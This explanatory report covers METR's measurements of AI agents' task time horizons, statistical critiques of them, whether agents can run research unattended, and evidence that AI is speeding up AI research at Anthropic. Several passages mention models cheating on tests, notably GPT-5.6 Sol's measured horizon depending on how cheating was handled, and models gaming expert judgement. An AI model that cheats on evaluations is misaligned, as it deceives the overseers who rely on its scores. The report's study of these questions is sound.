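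Repeated attempts also help less than you would expect from a 50% success rate. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the first version of the measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Five attempts at each task would therefore probably leave about a third of them unsolved, whereas five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

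Across models, an agent tends to either succeed or fail consistently on a given task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculate that if runs were independent, all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they do 83% of the time. Running thousands of copies of one agent is therefore a weak way to complete longer tasks, because the copies tend to fail on the same ones.

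The people METR hires also start without knowledge of the project, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the code might finish a "four-hour" task much sooner, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can replace half a day of an experienced researcher's work.

### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and the researchers saw signs that growth had sped up in 2024.

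METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and replaced the software that ran the tests. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since the start of 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since the start of 2024.

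The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, not because the models had improved between the two calculations. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, for instance, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR concludes that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

The table gives the January estimates, followed by a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 that METR's Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

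| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
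| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours |

The intervals are much wider for the models with the longest horizons. The upper end is about three times the lower end for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 12 times for Claude Opus 4.6. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. This lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the newest models are slightly high.

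METR wrote in its progress report for February that version 1.1 of its test was almost saturated, meaning that few of the tasks were still too hard for the best models. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. It presents results from a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months.

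At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original seven-month doubling time. But a doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. The November figure therefore supports the view that growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average, but not that it sped up again during 2026.

METR's trend applies best to work that a program can score. Models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the trend implies.

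### Errors in the human times

An agent's time horizon can be only as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it. In version 1.1, METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates instead. Timings were scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for today's models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The November suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates. Measured times are hard to get because timing four people on a single 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and some of those people may fail.

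*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on November 29, tested how much these weaknesses matter. METR's calculation treats the time a human takes on each task as exactly known. The check included the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons and doubling times.

The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's timings were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people's times typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

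This doesn't change the trend, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor cancels out. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, a model measured at one hour has a two-hour horizon, and a successor measured at two hours has a four-hour one. The horizon still doubles in the same number of months.

Failed human attempts are another source of error. METR averages only successful attempts, so a person who gives up after ten hours has no effect on the recorded time. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires know little about each project. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has shown which is larger.

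An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. Suppose METR's estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice too high for 40-hour tasks. Measured progress from one hour to 40 would then be actual progress from one hour to 20, which is 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.4 months, which is more than 20% longer but still much shorter than seven months.

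ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the others. METR would then have underestimated recent models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate. The people may have differed in skill, since METR says those who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks.

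### Few long tasks

Even with perfect timings, the estimates would rest on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that then separated the best models. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do. The critic was concerned that the chart measured the skills these companies were working on hardest and so might be a poor guide to other skills, but did not accuse them of aiming at the chart.

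The METR note of January 22, 2026, states that its author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The enlarged suite, which METR released a week later, partly answered the critic's first point. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate under the first version and 2.3 times under version 1.1.

The second point still holds against a general claim about AI, but METR doesn't make one. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, though it found similar exponential trends in the other fields it examined. The overlap is less of a problem for recursive self-improvement, because software and machine learning are a large part of AI research.

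Comparisons between neighbouring models are less reliable than the overall trend. The intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, overlap from 2 hours 50 minutes to 8 hours. METR notes that errors in comparisons are somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, a single new result is weak evidence that the pace has changed. These errors are far too small to explain the rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

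### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026, using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a set of methods best known from school exams, to estimate how hard each task was for AI models. In an exam, these methods estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil together, based on which pupils answered which questions correctly. Nguyen and Fithian modelled the relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans as a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

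The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI models than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

To check whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise, the researchers divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the models to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions of their method had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 measures.

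This finding affects the trend's earlier points more than its latest ones. The largest corrections apply to GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models in the data, the straight line and the flexible curves give nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they set human time aside and plotted their own estimates of each model's ability, rescaled for comparison, the points almost matched METR's. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI models have improved, even where the hours and minutes on its vertical axis are wrong.

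Other critics dispute how fast time horizons are growing or how long they are. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's data fit several growth paths. Moss also finds that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

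METR says that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fits the growth in task length much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It has seen no sign of the slowdown that an S-shaped curve would eventually produce. However, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, as METR notes, so the data can't show when growth will slow.

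The opposite criticism is that a fixed 50% threshold hides how quickly AI models are catching up with people, who also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human participants. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The faster figure is partly a product of the definition. As a model's reliability curve approaches the human one, the point where they cross moves to longer tasks at an increasing rate, and it disappears once the model is more reliable at every length. This horizon is therefore useful for estimating when models will match people on these tasks, but it is a poor measure of steady progress.

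### Extending the line

If we assume a 40-hour working week and a horizon that keeps doubling at a constant rate, we can calculate when the horizon would reach a working month or a working year. The resulting dates follow from these assumptions and are not predictions.

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to 40 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about four times as long as a 40-hour week, so reaching it takes just over two doublings.

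| Target | Doublings from 40 hours | Time at 3.6 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | about 7 months | about 14 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | about 20 months | about 40 months |

If we count from the November update, agents would be able to finish tasks a working year long by the summer of 2028 at the faster rate and by early 2030 at the slower one. Both dates would be somewhat earlier if we counted from the release of the models concerned, as METR does in its plots.

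The date when agents reach a horizon of one working year depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon today were 17 or 92 hours instead of 40, that date would be about four months later or earlier, respectively, at the faster rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months instead would delay it by 19 months. Moss's tenfold correction at 80% success would also only cause a delay, which Moss estimates at no more than about a year.

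Such a result would be hard to check. If the faster rate held, a person who began a one-year task in November 2026 would finish only about eight months before agents could complete tasks of that length. METR would have to rely even more on estimates of human time, or break long projects into parts, which would not fully test whether agents can complete a long project.

The calculation also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with task length beyond a week as it did below a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must. If difficulty barely rises over some range of longer tasks, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon would jump from weeks to months with little real improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the horizon would grow more slowly even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

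## Does finishing long tasks mean agents can run research unattended?

METR's best-known time horizon is the length of task that an agent finishes half the time. A company that left agents alone for months to develop its next model would need them to succeed much more often, or would need a dependable way to catch their failures. The agents would also have to decide what to work on, and tasks that come with full instructions don't test that ability.

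### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple link between a task's length and an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a skilled person would need. Its success rate then falls in the way that a radioactive sample decays:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

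Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The best agents can now finish tasks of about a working week, so let the half-life h, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, be 40 hours. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. It would finish a 160-hour task, which is four working weeks or four half-lives, about 6% of the time.

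The formula makes sense if a long task is a series of steps, failure at any step can ruin the whole task, and agents rarely repair their earlier mistakes. Ord offered it as a rough fit to METR's tasks and left open whether it holds for others. It may not fit some sets of tasks at all. METR notes that OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, although price should roughly track the hours a job takes.

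### When failures become rarer

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life formula. If k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. At a k of 0.6, the risk of failure per hour is four times as high after one hour as after 32.

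The table applies each curve to an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

| Curve | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life, k = 1 | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 11 hours | 22 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37, the value for people | 1.9 hours | under 2 seconds | 31% |

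A falling failure rate therefore makes month-long work more feasible and short tasks less reliable than the half-life model predicts. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton was probably right. METR's logistic curve, with the slope used in the earlier example, gives a 23% chance of success on the 160-hour task. The half-life model's figure of 6% is probably too pessimistic, but even at 23% an agent would fail on more than three projects in four.

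Longer horizons would eventually fix this. To finish 160-hour tasks 80% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 500 hours on the half-life curve, or about 1,060 hours if k is 0.6. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach those horizons in 13 or 17 months. A 99% success rate would take 29 or 44 months, so the choice of curve matters more when the required reliability is higher.

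Nobody knows which curve is right at a 99% success rate. The last row of the table implies that people fail more than one time in a hundred on any task longer than two seconds, which shows how inaccurate a curve can be far from the data it was fitted to. Ord calculates that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and finds no way to choose between them from the data. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at a failure rate of one in 10,000. The gap between two minutes and 35 minutes may also matter less than it seems, since Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of those lengths are almost equally difficult for models.

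The failure rate could fall even if agents don't learn as they work. Ord had already pointed out in the half-life paper that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of its tasks and 160 hours on the rest. It would finish about 45% of 40-hour tasks and 25% of 160-hour ones. A single half-life that gave 45% at 40 hours would give only 4% at 160 hours. The agent's failure rate would fall as it worked because it would already have failed most of the hard tasks. People's low value of k could have a similar explanation, since METR's human data combine strong and weak performers.

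If people do recover from mistakes better than agents, longer horizons alone may not make agents as good at it. Hamilton found that more capable models fail less often throughout a task, but saw no clear sign that their k moves towards the human value. The estimates of k for weaker models are unreliable because those models failed so early.

### Measured 80% horizons

The measured 80% horizons are closer to the Weibull curves than to a constant failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours, and with a Weibull curve where k is 0.6, it would be 1.8 hours. METR's estimate is a little over one hour.

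Part of this gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours. The Weibull curve and most of the logistic ones predicted results about equally well on groups of tasks that METR had left out of the fitting.

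Agents have much shorter horizons on companies' own work than on benchmarks. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark horizons he estimates for the same models. But he infers those benchmark horizons from a general capability index instead of measuring them, and some of the companies' tasks may be impossible for any agent. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to finish 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the half-life curve, that would make its 80% horizon nearly four times shorter, which could explain some of the 33-fold gap at OpenAI but not all of it.

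### Checking, restarting and trying in parallel

An agent working unattended can retry after a failure. On the half-life curve, if the agent learns only at the end of the 160-hour task whether it has succeeded, it needs 16 attempts on average, or 2,560 hours of work measured in human time. If a reliable test checks each quarter of the project and the agent repeats any quarter that fails, it needs an average of two attempts per quarter, or 320 hours in total.

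Running attempts in parallel takes less time than running them one after another, but the total work is the same. If 16 agents each try the whole project, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Someone or something then has to recognise the successful result, because choosing one of the 16 at random brings the chance of success back to 6%, the same as for a single attempt.

An imperfect test is least useful when successes are rare. Suppose a test passes every correct result and 10% of wrong ones, and one in 16 attempts at the whole project is correct. In 16 attempts, the test passes on average one correct result and 1.5 wrong ones, so a result that passes has only a 40% chance of being correct. The same test works better on quarters of the project, because half the attempts at each quarter are correct. About 91% of the quarters that pass are correct, so four passing quarters are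 all correct 68% of the time.

These calculations overstate the value of retrying because they assume that attempts are independent, when copies of an agent tend to fail on the same tasks. Dividing a project can also make success less likely. If k is 0.6, one agent working straight through finishes the 160-hour project 20% of the time, while four fresh agents doing a quarter each, with no tests in between, succeed 6% of the time. If failures become rarer because the agent is learning about the project, each handover loses some of what it has learned.

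The evaluator therefore determines how far agents can get without people. Software tests are among the better evaluators, but they miss a lot. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects reviewed agents' code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark of real software problems. They would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed the tests. The study dates from March 2026 and covers agents that were recent then, so it doesn't include Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra.

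A change that a maintainer rejects may need only a small correction, and METR says human feedback or better prompting might have made the agents more useful. Code quality has probably improved since then. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by May 2026. Tests also miss deliberate cheating. METR (2026) found that the horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

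In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including newer ones, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### Can agents judge research?

Agents could depend less on people if they could write good tests themselves. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal, however, writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. In either account, agents left to improve themselves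 would still need people to write the tests used to decide which changes to keep.

METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. This matters for AI research because researchers often have to decide whether an argument is sound before anyone can run an experiment. In September, METR (2026) had used a set of rated conceptual arguments as one of five tasks to assess whether Opus 5.5 would greatly accelerate research at Anthropic.

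Anthropic's comparison of research decisions looks much more favourable at first. It used recorded sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Each model saw the work up to a certain moment and proposed the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model of November 2025.

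However, Anthropic had picked the 129 moments because the researcher was about to take a detour. A sensible alternative will often beat a choice known to have gone badly, so the 64% does not show that the model has better judgement than the researcher. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If every moment were one of these two kinds, researchers would have to be about to take a detour at about two thirds of them for the model's suggestions to be better half of the time.

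Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison with human judgement. It is better for measuring progress between models, because they all faced the same moments. The gain of 13 points in about five months is probably too large to be luck, though the judge was also a Claude model and might favour suggestions that resemble its own. A model with this skill could already give a useful second opinion when a project seems to be going wrong.

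### Will agents learn research taste?

Anthropic suggests that models may acquire research taste as they acquired other skills they once lacked, such as explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. It also argues that AI advances mostly when researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and seldom through brilliant new ideas. Agents are already good at much of this iterative work, so they could do a great deal of research without taste if progress needs little of it.

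One reason to doubt that agents can run research unattended is that some of the skills it requires are hard to train. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. If each direction took six months to evaluate, a company pursuing 50 at once would learn the outcomes of 100 a year, whereas a coding model can get feedback from thousands of tests in a day.

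Companies could train models on experts' opinions instead of waiting for results. However, experts can be wrong about which ideas will work, and a model may learn to write proposals that merely sound good to them. Recorded research sessions are more promising. Anthropic's test used a method that compares a decision with what happened afterwards, and the same method could produce training examples. A company running thousands of agents would have plenty of sessions. But most of the examples would concern decisions whose results are known within hours or days.

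Research taste may therefore develop unevenly. Models have become better at choosing the next step and designing evaluations, but they are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs can produce the judgement needed to choose which problems to work on. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

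Anthropic's more cautious argument is that progress could still speed up if people kept choosing the research directions and agents did the rest. A company might leave agents alone for days to debug a training run or tune a method, while its researchers decided which projects get computing power for the next six months. A network with many owners could also rely on people for those decisions, but agents outside anyone's control would have to make them on their own.

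## Is AI already speeding up AI research inside the companies?

AI can speed up a company's research even if its researchers still choose every project. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve compared with an earlier period. This pace rises by less than the labour uplift because progress also depends on computing power.

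### Anthropic's figures for spring 2026

Anthropic has published more about this than most companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI.

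The 80% figure is the share of code that Claude writes, and the resulting speed-up is much smaller than it might suggest. Suppose writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, and Claude now does 80% of the writing instantly. The engineer would work only 1.7 times as fast, and less than that after counting the time spent checking Claude's code. But 80% is probably too low an estimate of Claude's share. If engineers merged eight times as much code and wrote a fifth of it by hand, they would be typing 1.6 times as much as before. That is hard to believe when one employee reported having written no code for about five months.

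Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality. AI may use more lines for the same job. People also use it to write code they otherwise wouldn't have bothered with. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that sharply reduced one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company hadn't considered them worth four years of a person's time. On the other hand, the figure leaves out any help with work other than coding.

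The poll avoids part of this problem, since it asked about projects staff would have worked on anyway. It still relies on people's impressions, and Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it.

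Workers' estimates of the speedup depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimate of how much the value of their work had increased was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI made software developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

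That trial is now out of date, and newer trials probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest trial was missing some of the keenest AI users and the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. It concluded that the measured speed-up was probably a lower bound.

### From lines of code to labour uplift

Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out the labour uplift from the eightfold increase in code. The argument in Kwa (2026) is that researchers reveal how useful extra code is by how they divide their time. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and AI helps only with code, then

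labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa estimates to be about half. The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other research work (see table).

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Implied share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
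| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If other work is the bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can replace other work, they code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects almost cancel out when code output has grown about eightfold.

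The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about two. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, yet output rose to eight times the old level by spring 2026. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, although others at METR disagree with the modelling. Even a 1.3-fold speed-up in the rest of researchers' work would raise the basic estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

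### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Labour uplift is an input to research progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined whether progress itself had sped up. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's data on staffing, training compute, AI use and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models.

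METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

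| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4× |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in almost two, whereas a rate of 1.1 times would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

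Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so models that were never released still count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could instead be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible.

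METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which led them to bring their forecasts forward. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

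METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks. The 80% figure is therefore a judgement by people who have seen evidence that isn't public.

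### How much weight can the index bear?

Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to independent tests. Constant inflation would not matter, since METR compares rates of growth, but inflation that grew after October 2025 would look like acceleration. The analysis also suggests that Mythos Preview scored well because it was unusually large, in which case progress might later slow again. Later internal models and METR's finding about training compute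 count against this explanation.

The best models now get most of the answers right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so measuring their abilities depends more on small differences in scores. The benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how closely progress on such tasks tracks progress on messier work, where agents have been weaker.

The choice of baseline may matter even more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for an earlier acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.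 The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Epoch AI links that speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore speed up progress a great deal without AI doing more of the research.

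It also means that METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, may mix a slow period with a faster one. Suppose Anthropic progressed at one unit a year in the first half of the baseline and two units a year in the second, for an average of 1.5. A later rate of 2.85 would be 1.9 times the average, but only 1.4 times the rate just before October 2025. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

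Counting discoveries would avoid the problems of benchmarks, because public records of discoveries don't depend on a company's choice of tests. In an August 2026 METR note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush use such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to ask whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. But the records are a better guide to what models can do than to how fast companies improve them, because a single strong model could produce a burst of discoveries even if its successors arrived no faster. The note also came out before the Navier–Stokes proof.

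### Why doubling progress may take a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

**Algorithms are only part of progress.** AI capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to become twice as fast, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they normally supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds. Cotra widens this range to two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

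**Research takes computing power as well as labour**, because researchers need to test their ideas. If both matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so finding better algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in hiring and computing power made up for this at the old pace, but hiring has not sped up to match the new one. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep rising just to hold progress at its higher rate. Cotra suggests that after several months the uplift may need to be about tenfold.

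The table shows the calculation for the last step, assuming that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year, that labour and experiments matter equally, and that new ideas get harder to find at the same rate as in the earlier worked example (β = 0.5).

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 5× | 7× |
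| 2.5× | 6× | 9× | 14× |
| 3× | 9× | 16× | 27× |

Tenfold is a reasonable central value, but it depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 1, the middle row would exceed 30 after six months. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

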